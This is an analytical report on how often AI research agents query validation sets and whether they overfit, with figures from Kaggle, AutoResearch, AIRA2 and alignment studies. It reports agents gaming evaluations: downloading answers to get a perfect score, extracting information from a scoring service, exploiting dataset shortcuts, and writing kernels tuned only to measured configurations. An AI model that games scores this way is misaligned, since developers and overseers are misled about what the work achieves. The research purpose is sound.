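Kaggle's daily limits keep each team's number of submissions low. According to *Towards impactful challenges* (2023), a script for Motl's entry in the Higgs boson contest submitted slightly altered parameters five times a day, the most the platform allowed. With a script, a person can submit as often as any agent, so only the platform's rule kept the count low in this case. Organisers set such limits on purpose. In *About the number of submission*, AmaurySu asked for 15 or 20 submissions a day instead of five in a contest on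 another platform, AIcrowd. The reply was that a much higher limit would lead to overfitting of the test set.

A team that submits five times a day can make 500 submissions in a 100-day contest, but most teams make far fewer. In a photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt analysed, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, an average of about nine each, scored on a public set of 3,600 examples.

Whole contests can receive many more submissions. In the data Roelofs and colleagues collected, a contest on predicting loan defaults had 132,097 submissions and 9,749 public examples. Another, on recognising icebergs in radar images, had 42,936 submissions and 674 public examples, or about 64 submissions per example. If each contest lasted 100 days, they received about 1,300 and 430 submissions a day.

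Nobody seems to have counted how many models researchers have scored on ImageNet. The closest available figure is for CIFAR-10, which more than 15,000 papers have used. If each paper involved between 10 and 100 evaluations on the test set, which is a guess, the total would be between 150,000 and 1.5 million, or 27 to 270 a day over 15 years.

Research groups learned from one another much more slowly than these daily rates suggest. If they learned from one another's papers twice a year, 15 years would contain only about 30 rounds between groups, plus each group's private rounds.

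### Agents with cheap and expensive runs

AutoResearch uses five-minute training runs, so an agent can run many experiments in a day. Karpathy's agent averaged about 350. Another user wrote in an article for O'Reilly that the agent ran 40 experiments overnight, three of which crashed. SkyPilot, whose software runs computing jobs on cloud machines, gave an agent 16 GPUs. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments and got valid results from about 700.

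Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search, run in spring 2026. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code worked for two weeks on a public contest to train a small language model to a target validation loss in as few steps as possible. Together they made about 10,000 runs, or roughly 700 a day, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. In its first session, Claude Code spent a total of about 22 hours waiting for the user, despite instructions to keep going.

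Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 more searches with 18 models on the same task. The agents had no internet access and could not see one another's results, so these searches should not be added up into one long adaptive search. The researchers could see the results, however, and for most models they started at least three searches, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. This adds a round of selection that does not appear in any agent's own log.

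When training takes more compute, agents make fewer queries. Each method in the alignment study trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a team of five agents tried about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, which is at least 75 a day. In a separate experiment, the same researchers had an agent improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model. The agent was allowed to change only the training data, and it tested just over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or about 20 a day.

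Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, estimate that an agent that waits for each result can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heavier Kaggle tasks. Their own system runs eight GPUs in parallel and evaluates about eight times as many, which would be 8 to 160 a day. In *MLE Agents* (2026), which covers large recommendation systems, each candidate trains on 64 GPUs and takes a median of 3.54 hours from submission to result. The agent tests about seven candidates at a time, so it could test at most about 47 a day if it never paused. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the median run takes 2.5 hours, so the agent would complete about ten a day if it ran them one after another. Its whole research programme used only about 150 training jobs.

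The table compares these figures. It assumes that each Kaggle contest lasted 100 days. The language-model searches measure loss on running text, so they have no comparable number of examples.

| Who makes the queries | Queries of one holdout | Queries per day | Queries per holdout example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default contest, all teams | 132,097 | 1,300 | 14 |
| Iceberg contest, all teams | 42,936 | 430 | 64 |
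| One team at five a day, loan default contest | 500 | 5 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 researchers (guess) | 150,000 to 1.5 million | 27 to 270 | 15 to 150 |
| AutoResearch, Karpathy's run | 700 | 350 | – |
| AutoResearch on 16 GPUs | 700 | 2,100 | – |
| Two agents on the speedrun | 10,000 | 700 | – |
| Five alignment agents, one problem | 150 | 75 or more | 0.75 |
| Heavy Kaggle tasks, one GPU | – | 1 to 20 | – |
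| Recommendation systems, 64 GPUs per run | – | up to 47 | – |

The figure of 0.75 for the alignment agents is calculated with each benchmark of about 200 examples as its own holdout. The daily rate for AutoResearch on 16 GPUs is based on the assumption that the agent could have kept up its pace for 24 hours.

### Parallel runs add candidates, not rounds

An agent can make more queries by running experiments in parallel, but this doesn't lengthen the chain of adaptive queries. In SkyPilot's experiment, the agent would have completed about ten experiments an hour with one GPU, or 80 in eight hours, each informed by the one before. With 16 GPUs, it ran experiments in waves of 10 to 13. Each wave still took about six minutes, so the number of rounds stayed at about 80 while the number of valid results rose to 700.

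If the additional queries are not adaptive, they add little bias, because bias grows only with √(log k). In the earlier example of a 2,000-item test set, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raised the bias from 2.2 points to 3.4. In the adaptive worst case, the same hundredfold increase would make the error ten times as large.

Most agents fall between these cases because they run several experiments in parallel, then use the results to plan the next batch. The earlier coin-flip example, in which each edit reverses 100 of a sheet's 10,000 random answers, illustrates this. In this version, the agent keeps the best edit from each batch if it raises the score, while true accuracy stays at 50%.

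| Schedule | Queries | Rounds | Expected holdout score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 edits of the first sheet, all at once | 720 | 1 | 50.3% |
| 80 edits, one after another | 80 | 80 | 52.3% |
| 80 waves of nine edits | 720 | 80 | 56% |
| 720 edits, one after another | 720 | 720 | 57% |

Spreading 720 queries over 80 rounds instead of running them all in one raises the inflation from 0.3 points to about 6. Parallel runs can also increase inflation. It more than doubles when an 80-round search tests nine edits per round instead of one, because each round then starts from the luckiest of nine edits. An agent that merges many parallel results can overfit badly in just two rounds, as the boosting attack does.

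Sharing results has a similar effect. The five alignment agents posted every result to a common forum, so each could build on the others' work, and their 150 queries formed chains of about 30 rounds. Sharing also seems to help real progress. On the sycophancy problem, a team with the forum closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17% for a team without it, although the researchers ran each version only once.

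### Where agents are faster

Cost explains most of the differences in how many evaluations agents run. SkyPilot's session cost less than $300, or about 30 cents per submitted experiment. A candidate in *MLE Agents* used up to 227 GPU-hours, including time spent waiting, which would cost up to about $450 at SkyPilot's price of about $2 per GPU-hour. At these rates, a thousand queries would cost about $300 for SkyPilot and up to $450,000 for *MLE Agents*.

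Nearly all of these agents query faster than a single Kaggle team that makes 500 submissions in 100 days. At the rates above, SkyPilot's agent would need about six hours for 500 queries, the alignment agents about a week and the recommendation agent 11 days. An agent on one GPU would need between 25 and 500 days on the heavy Kaggle tasks, so it might be slower than the team.

When a single training run takes hours on many GPUs, agents still make fewer queries than a large crowd of people. To match the 132,097 submissions to the loan default contest, SkyPilot's agent would have to keep up its pace for about two months, and the two speedrun agents for six. The alignment agents would need almost five years and the recommendation agent almost eight. But the contest submissions came from thousands of separate searches, and each team's own chain probably ran no longer than a few hundred rounds,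 which a single AutoResearch agent can exceed in two days.

When a holdout is small, an agent's queries per test example come closer to the total for a crowd of people. After at most two days, the alignment agents had made 0.75 queries per test example on an average benchmark. That is about 15 times as many as one Kaggle team would make on the loan default test set if it submitted the maximum every day for 100 days, though far below the total for all teams. If a developer gives an agent a holdout of a few hundred examples and five-minute runs, the agent could pass even the iceberg contest's 64 queries per example within weeks. With 200 examples, that takes 12,800 queries, or 37 days at Karpathy's pace.

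An agent's later queries also tend to bring smaller real gains. SkyPilot's agent lowered the validation loss from 1.003 to 0.981 in roughly its first 200 experiments, but only from 0.977 to 0.974 after about experiment 420. By then, the type of GPU affected the loss more than most ideas did. Identical settings reached a loss about 0.005 lower on the faster of the two types, which allowed more training in five minutes. The agent noticed this and began to re-test its best candidates on the faster type.

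Comparing one agent with thousands of contestants also understates how many evaluations agents can run, because many developers can run agents on the same public benchmark, just as many people once tested models on CIFAR-10. Four agents working at the pace of Karpathy's agent would make more queries a day than all the teams in the loan default contest combined. If agents published their results as they went, others could build on them within minutes instead of waiting months for a paper.

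## Do research agents overfit their validation sets?

Three studies have compared agents' validation scores with results on data the agents never queried. The earliest, from 2025, reported systematic overfitting. In March 2026, several of the same researchers blamed unreliable scoring instead. A study from June 2026 found almost no gap when agents saw only scores. The studies gave their agents very different kinds of feedback, which explains much of the disagreement.

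### Medals in past Kaggle competitions

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per competition. It wrote solutions, revised promising ones and submitted the one with the best validation score. MLE-bench scored the submission on test data that the agent couldn't query, and awarded a medal if the score would have ranked high enough among the human contestants.

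The agent computed the validation scores with its own code. It was instructed to use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled examples into five parts, trains a model on four, scores it on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used for scoring, and averages the five scores.

Toledo and colleagues measured how much relying on validation scores reduced agents' performance by replacing those scores with test scores at different stages. When test scores were used only to pick the final submission, the share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched. When test scores also guided the whole search, the increase was 9.4 to 16.6 points. Most of the loss therefore occurred at the last step, when the agent chose among solutions it had already found.

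In long runs, agents' real medal rates also began to fall while their validation scores kept rising. Over 24 hours, the medal rate estimated from validation scores kept climbing for AIDE, an agent that always builds on its best solution so far, but its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, the researchers' own version of AIDE reached a real medal rate of about 53% before declining, and another agent, which spread its effort over more branches of the search, began to decline after about 50 hours.

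The 9 to 13 points overstate the damage, because choosing by test score is also subject to the winner's curse. Suppose that an agent's solutions are all equally good, that their test errors are independent, and that a medal requires a test score one standard error above their true performance. A solution picked without looking at the test scores wins a medal 16% of the time. The best of three by test score wins one about 40% of the time, and the best of 100 almost always does, even though nothing has overfit the validation set. The effect is smaller for real solutions because they share many errors, but some of the 9 to 13 points must be luck of this kind. The same is true of the roughly 10 points that the study gained by submitting the top three solutions by validation score and counting only the best test result.

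Luck in the test scores can't explain why long runs got worse, because that comparison used the solutions the agents would have submitted. But these experiments had no fixed holdout either. An agent could split the data differently for each solution, and it had all the labels its scoring code used. Its validation score could therefore rise because it had adapted to the examples or because its newest solution used a more generous scoring procedure.

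### Hidden splits and outside scoring in AIRA2

An error in one agent's code shows how bad such a procedure can be. The agent was competing to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that it stored the true outcomes as names but set the scoring function to use the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned a log-loss of 0.0, the best possible score, whatever the model predicted.

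A search that keeps the solution with the best reported score will keep such a solution indefinitely. If 1% of solutions contained an error like this, a search would have a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 solutions and a 95% chance in 300. Longer runs would then tend to end with worse submissions even if the agent learned nothing about individual validation examples.

AIRA2, a system built by researchers at Meta, takes scoring away from the agent. Before the search begins, a fixed random split assigns 80% of the labelled examples to training, 10% to a search set and 10% to a selection set. The agent sees labels only for the training examples. When it submits a solution, a separate program scores it on the search set and returns the result. After the search, the system uses the selection set to pick the final submission.

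The researchers ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions and compared it with a version in which agents validated their own solutions. They measured percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human leaderboard entries that a submission would beat.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hidden splits, outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents validate their own solutions | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

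These averages have standard errors of about 4 points. The version with self-validation stalled after 24 hours, but there is little evidence that it got worse. The fall of 0.5 points is much smaller than the standard errors, and the share of runs with a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for overfitting in the full system. They reasoned that if agents were overfitting the search set, choosing the final submission by search score would give worse test results as the run went on. But test results kept improving, and were nearly as good as those from choosing by score on the unseen selection set. The researchers concluded that the earlier decline came from evaluation noise, not memorised data.

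The ablation in the table can't establish this on its own because it changes several things at once. The full system fixes the split, hides the labels, prevents agents from writing their own scoring code and uses a separate set for the final choice. It also trains on less data, which should hurt its performance. Any of the first four changes could have produced the improvement, and two of them, hidden labels and a separate selection set, are standard protections against overfitting.

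Other details make adaptive overfitting an unlikely main cause. A gap caused by reusing a holdout should start small and grow, but this one was already 16.5 points after three hours, compared with 19.7 after 72. Ordinary sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. An agent that follows the cross-validation instructions scores each solution on every labelled example, ten times as many as the search set contains, so its sampling error should be only about a third as large. This leaves coding errors and inconsistent procedures as the most plausible causes. To confirm this, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by keeping the outside scoring but drawing a new random split for every solution.

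The comparison of the two selection rules is cleaner because only the set used to pick the winner changes. It shows that making the final choice on a reused set lowered test performance only slightly. However, it doesn't measure how far the search scores were inflated. Test performance can improve while the search score improves faster, as happened in the self-improvement loop of Sun and colleagues. Both rules also choose from the same pool of solutions, all developed using feedback from the search set. If that feedback had pushed the whole pool towards quirks of the search set, choosing with the selection set could only have found the least affected solution.

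A direct measurement would compare each solution's score on the search set with its score on the selection set. AIRA2 calculated both for every solution, so its records contain the necessary data.

The number of queries was also modest. At the rates the researchers estimate for heavier tasks, eight GPUs would evaluate between 24 and 480 solutions in 72 hours. They write that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

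Hiding the labels doesn't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. On a different benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit of the code found problems in five of those. In a task on financial questions, the agent downloaded the original dataset from the internet and built a table of the correct answers, which gave it a perfect score. A developer who saw only the scores could have mistaken this leakage for an excellent method.

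### Models that a short message can specify

The June 2026 study starts from a theory about why human researchers overfitted their test sets so little. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, proposed that overfitting depends on how much information about the test set ends up in the final model, regardless of how many models researchers tried. They measured this information by the length of the shortest description that would let an expert reproduce the result.

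The expert must be "informed", knowing everything discovered before the test set existed, and "unbiased", knowing nothing discovered since, because later ideas may have become popular by doing well on that test set. The title refers to the story of a man who sleeps for twenty years. For ImageNet, the expert understands "train with momentum 0.9", since momentum is an old optimisation technique. But batch normalisation, a way of rescaling signals inside a network, dates from after the test set was made, so the description has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

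The description can leave out the trained network's millions of weights. The referee trains a new network from random starting weights, and the method counts as reproducible if it works for most random starts.

The error bound follows from the one for models chosen in advance. There are at most 2ᵇ messages of b bits. The referee turns each message into a model without consulting the test set, so someone could have listed all 2ᵇ models before collecting it. Substituting k = 2ᵇ into the bound for k fixed models gives the limit stated earlier for a model that uses at most b bits of information from the test set. The limit doesn't depend on the number of queries, so a researcher may have tried a million models, as long as the final one has a short description.

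The boosting attack on 10,000 coin-flip questions is an example of a long description. Someone who already had the 1,000 random answer sheets would still need 1,000 bits to rebuild the combined sheet, one per sheet to say whether to reverse it. For 1,000 bits, the bound allows an error of up to 19 points, and the attack produces about 10.

Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015. It took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English words and whether the referee already knew the methods of AlexNet, a network developed just before the 2012 ImageNet contest. ResNet-152's first five guesses missed the correct label for 4.49% of the 50,000 test images. Using a version of the bound that is tighter for low error rates, Arora and Zhang calculated that the network's true error was at most 7.4% with the shortest description and 9.5%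 with the longest. Years of test-set reuse could therefore have made the measured error at most 3 to 5 percentage points too low, though this is far from proof that there was no overfitting.

### An explorer and a reproducer

Human referees can't forget what they have learned since 2012, so the description has to be judged in the imagination. An AI agent can start with no memory of an earlier run, and Bertran and colleagues used this to turn the idea into an experiment with three roles, all filled by Claude Opus:

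1. An explorer runs an ordinary research loop. It sees its scores on the validation set but never the examples.
2. Each time the explorer reaches a new best score, a compressor reads its logs and code and writes a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) that describes the winning method.
3. A reproducer receives only this prompt and the training data. It writes its own code and trains a model without any validation feedback or tuning.

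If the reproducer's model does about as well as the explorer's, everything useful the explorer learned from the validation set must have fit in the prompt.

The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, training a small language model and training a model of human preferences. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens for the language model, and each task had a holdout set of the same size that the agents could not access. The explorers ran for up to several hundred iterations, and their validation and holdout scores improved together on every task.

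The explorers reached 41 new bests, which the study calls checkpoints. With 32-token prompts, reproducers matched the explorer on 38 of them. The other three were image classifiers, two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Doubling the prompt to 64 tokens gave the same count.

For the language model, the researchers shortened the prompt further. The explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. A 16-token prompt still reproduced the explorer's performance, but an 8-token prompt, from which the compressor had dropped the batch size and two details of the network, performed much worse.

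"Matched" is a loose standard here. A reproducer matched an explorer if its validation score was no more than 5% worse in relative terms, so 89.3% accuracy was enough to match 94%. An explorer with 94% accuracy could therefore have gained 4 points purely from quirks of the validation set and still been matched.

Some tasks were also easy to pass. The researchers gave reproducers a blank prompt on six of the tasks, and the reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. They averaged 79.2% accuracy on the census task and 91.1% on the film-review task. Explorers with limited feedback finished at 81.9% and 94.3%, and Bertran and colleagues report that these explorers did at least as well on the holdout as those with full scores. A blank prompt would therefore probably have passed at all eight checkpoints on these two tasks. The gene-expression task gives much stronger evidence.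 Reproducers with a blank prompt reached 61.8% accuracy there, compared with a final result of about 75%, so the actual prompt clearly contained what the explorer had discovered.

The formal guarantee is weak at these lengths. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can carry about 550 bits, and the bound allows an error of 20 points on 5,000 validation examples or 6 points on 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely even though the compressor writes in familiar machine learning shorthand. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model. For the explorer's model, the best evidence is that its validation and holdout scores stayed close.

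On the public benchmarks, that comparison cannot detect overfitting that Claude inherited from earlier research. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers made the validation set and the holdout by randomly splitting an evaluation set that people had already reused for years. Claude learned many of its methods from papers whose authors had tuned them on both halves, so any inherited overfitting would raise both scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. In Arora and Zhang's terms, the reproducer is informed but not unbiased. The gene-expression data avoid this problem because the researchers generated them artificially.

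### Feedback of one bit

In a second experiment, the explorer no longer saw its scores and learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. This restriction also gives a statistical guarantee for the explorer's own model. The researchers ran both kinds of explorer three times per task. On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as those with full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, their final validation and holdout accuracies differed by at most 1.9 points.

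This suggests that the agents weren't using the fine detail in their scores. Most of their useful decisions were between quite different methods, so they only needed to know which scored higher. An agent that works this way is unlikely to find by accident anything like the weighted votes in the strongest attacks, which depend on exact scores.

But one-bit feedback doesn't prevent overfitting. The agent in the earlier keep-or-revert example also used only whether an edit raised the score, yet its result was inflated by about 8 points after 1,000 attempts. The runs with one-bit feedback had a budget of 50 queries and stopped after seven improvements, far too early for such small gains to accumulate.

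### Overfitting on purpose

If short descriptions explain why the explorers' results held up, results that come from overfitting shouldn't survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues tried to make agents overfit. They gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them their only objective was to maximise the validation score. For five of the tasks, they also used a smaller validation set. For CIFAR-10, they cut it from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

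The explorers soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was better than the holdout score by more than 10% in relative terms. The researchers then used prompts of up to 128 tokens and flagged a checkpoint whenever the reproducer did more than 5% worse than the explorer. This flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

Some of the six alarms counted as false may have been correct. The 10% rule classified a checkpoint with an 8% gap between validation and holdout as not overfit, even though its score was badly inflated.

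Detecting 38 out of 38 cases is less impressive than it sounds, because these cases were easy. An instruction to also train on the validation examples fits into a very short prompt, but the reproducer doesn't have those examples and could follow the instruction only if the prompt contained them. Its model therefore performs about as well on the validation set as on any other new data, and a 5% threshold can hardly miss a gap of more than 10%. Neither threshold would have detected an agent that gained 2 points by adapting to its scores.

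The deliberate condition also changed several things at once from the main experiment, as did the two versions of AIRA2. The agents had smaller validation sets on some tasks, more aggressive instructions and direct access to the labels. Label access was clearly enough to compromise the validation set, since all the agents exploited it. It is still unknown what they would have done with 200 validation images and only scores. By the definitions used here, training on the validation set is leakage, so this part of the study shows that compression can catch leakage but provides little evidence about adaptive overfitting.

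### What a few hundred queries can show

Theory also predicts small gaps in the main experiment, unless the agent behaves like an attacker. The table uses two earlier calculations. One is how much luck is expected to raise the top score among several equally good models when any two differ in correctness on 4% of the examples. The other is how much the boosting attack inflates the score on questions with random yes-or-no answers.

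| Queries | Validation examples | Best of similar models | Boosting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 300 | 5,000 | 0.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 300 | 200 | 2.9 points | 34 points |
| 5,000 | 200 | 3.7 points | 50 points |

The small gaps that Bertran and colleagues observed rule out inflation close to what the attack produces on the validation sets of 5,000, where it would have been easy to see. This is useful because it was not obvious in advance that an agent would stay so far from the worst case over hundreds of rounds. But we can't tell from their results whether the explorers' scores were inflated slightly more than ordinary selection would produce. At 94% accuracy, the difference between scores on two separate sets of 5,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a true inflation of 0.6 points would barely stand out from the noise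 in a single run.

The results also do not show that short descriptions cause the small gaps. Similar models would have small gaps on sets of this size even if their recipes were long. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need an agent that produces methods too complicated to summarise but still receives only scores.

Automated searches without language models also show small gaps in this range. When the searches in *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* tuned a single method's settings, validation and test results stopped improving at the same time. The paper takes this as a sign that the searches had run out of better settings, since with overfitting the validation results would have kept improving after the test results stopped.

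By contrast, the explorers in the June 2026 study had plenty of real improvements left to find. They started from simple code, and each GPU training run lasted at most 5 to 10 minutes. On the gene-expression task, accuracy rose from about 57% to 75%. As on ImageNet, the gains were large, so noise was unlikely to be mistaken for improvement. None of the three studies isolates the harder case of an agent that starts from a carefully tuned recipe.

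The evidence is thinnest for small validation sets. Chen and colleagues gave their alignment agents benchmarks of about 200 examples, with about 150 queries each. These benchmarks fall in size between the six-model holdout in *cua-speedrun*, which the agent overfitted badly, and sets of 5,000 examples. The table suggests that selection alone could add 2 or 3 points on these benchmarks, and much more if agents accumulate lucky edits.

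Bertran and colleagues already have most of what they need to test this. They could repeat the CIFAR-10 task with the 200-image validation set, hide the images again, return only scores, and let the explorer continue for thousands of queries. At five minutes per run, 5,000 queries would take one agent about 17 days.

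## Gains that do not leave the benchmark they were found on

A larger validation set makes adaptive overfitting harder, but it doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a feature that all of a benchmark's examples share. Suppose an edit raises a model's score by 5 points on the holdout the agent queried, by 4 points on fresh examples from the same benchmark, and by 1 point on a different test of the same ability. Of the 5-point gain, 1 point is adaptive overfitting and 3 points are specific to the benchmark.

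Write S for the score on the queried holdout, P for population performance on the same benchmark, Q for population performance on the other test, and Δ for the change that the edit makes. Then

ΔS − ΔQ = (ΔS − ΔP) + (ΔP − ΔQ),

or 4 = 1 + 3 in the example. The statistical guarantees for reused holdouts limit only the first bracket. They bound the distance between S and P for examples drawn from one source, and Q doesn't appear in them. Ten million examples would shrink the first bracket to almost nothing and leave the second as it was.

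Gains on IFEval, a popular test of whether language models follow precise instructions, carry over only partly to other kinds of instruction. All its prompts use 25 instruction templates, such as a limit on the number of sentences. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, which tests 58 new kinds of instruction. The open model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Part of that gap is due to difficulty, because they deliberately chose hard instructions. Their training experiments are clearer evidence of limited transfer. Adding more of IFEval's own templates to the training data raised the IFEval score but made less difference on IFBench. Testing on fresh prompts from the same 25 templates could not have shown this.

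### Nine agents on one research problem

Wen and colleagues set agents an open problem in alignment research: how to train a strong model when a weaker model provides all the supervision. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "student" and "teacher" are the test accuracies of the strong and the weak model, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels.

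On a chat preference dataset, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% in five days, or 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. The 97% is a validation score because the agents had unlimited submissions. Some agents also extracted information from the scoring service.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, judging mathematics solutions and computer programs. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's predictions from before any training, which were much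 less accurate for code.

A trial at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as a different one, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original search. They also suspect their way of reading the large model's preferences was too crude, so the trial is weak evidence of how the best method would have done.

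Some of the agents' other discoveries were plainly about the datasets. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On coding, agents worked out how to group programs that came from the same language model, and which groups contained more correct programs. The researchers disqualified these shortcuts.

Such shortcuts also worked on the problems the researchers had set aside as an out-of-distribution test, such as harder programming questions. The two parts of each dataset differed in difficulty or source but evidently shared the pattern the agents had found. Requiring a short description would not rule out such shortcuts either, because "Choose the most common answer" would fit easily into the 32-token prompts that Bertran and colleagues used, and a fresh agent that followed it would get the same high score.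 Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterwards.

### Ten alignment failures, several benchmarks each

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the paper on the ten alignment problems mentioned earlier, built several benchmarks into the search. For each problem, a team of five agents had to improve a small language model on three to five benchmarks at once. The evaluator calculated the share of the headroom that a method closed on each benchmark,

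(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

and combined the shares in a geometric mean. If any benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero.

This rule penalises methods whose gains are uneven across benchmarks. In one restricted run, the winning method closed 41% of the headroom on one sycophancy benchmark but only 1.5% on another, and its overall score was 6.0%.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw a test example. After the search, the researchers scored the methods on a benchmark they had never mentioned to the agents. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over one or more turns of conversation, and a judge grades the result.

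The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom on the scored benchmarks, depending on the problem, according to a summary by Anthropic. The gains also extended beyond the benchmarks that guided the search. The top method outperformed the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten problems, and the audited methods outperformed the untrained model in almost every audit.

Some unseen benchmarks were less new than others, however. The one for power seeking used more games from a collection the agents were already working on, and the one for privacy was another part of a scored benchmark. The researchers also used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to audit. The audits are a stronger test because the researchers did not use their results to select anything.

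Side effects are harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but they tested each ability on only 200 to 300 questions, so they could have missed drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

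### What happened with a single benchmark

To test whether the number of benchmarks mattered, the researchers gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or other data that a model processes. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became easier to attack than before.

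The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, giving each team a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the headroom on the three benchmarks. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three measures that had not guided its search. For every team, one measure rose, two fell, and the average change was within 3 points of zero. This average mixes safety with helpfulness, because one of the measures was the share of harmless requests that the model still answered. The other two measured safety, so at least one safety score fell for every team.

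Luck is unlikely to explain gains this large. If the untrained model had scored 50%, closing 70.9% of the headroom would add 35 points, while picking the best of 150 equally good methods on 200 examples would add less than 10. Most of the gain would probably have held on fresh examples from the same benchmark, although the researchers didn't test this. The single-benchmark teams' methods were specific to the benchmark even though the teams never saw test examples. This counts against the paper's argument that an agent that never sees test examples "cannot overfit a benchmark".

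A model can do well on one jailbreak benchmark just by refusing more requests of every kind. The researchers rejected methods whose models refused too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, the methods rejected for this reason closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods.

Even with several benchmarks, methods with higher scores were not always safer. For two problems, the researchers used Petri to audit methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

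| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods near the median had almost all of the benefit. Chen and colleagues present this as a question rather than a result because they audited only four methods for each problem. The upper half of the leaderboard may reflect gains that matter only on the scored benchmarks. But small models trained for 30 minutes may also have been about as safe as they could get, or safety may have kept improving too slowly for four audits to detect.

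*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a single case in which further search made the result on hidden data worse. Within eight minutes, an agent looking for a formula to fit some data found one that explained 96% of the variance in the development data and 59% in hidden data outside the original range. It kept optimising the development score and ended up with a formula that did worse on the hidden data.

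### Computing kernels tuned to the measured cases

It is often hard to tell why a trained model's gain fails to transfer, but when the gain comes from a program, one can read the code. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) written by Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 for 10 scientific computing tasks and 12 cryptography tasks.

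Each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In every round, the model received the task description, the best kernel so far and detailed feedback, then wrote a new kernel. The new kernel replaced the previous best if it scored higher on the measured configurations, typically three problem sizes or parameter settings. After the search, Gallego ran the final kernel on a configuration not used in the search. The task descriptions called for code that would work in general, and no prompt encouraged the models to game the score.

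In 53 of the 65 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. Sixteen of these wins, or 30%, failed to transfer: on the hidden configuration, the kernel gave wrong results or was less than 5% faster. Gallego sorted the 16 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example: speed-up on measured configurations | Same kernel on the hidden configuration |
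|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming: the code favours the measured configurations | 11 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Overfitting: the general approach suits the measured data | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign: little room left for a speed-up | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |

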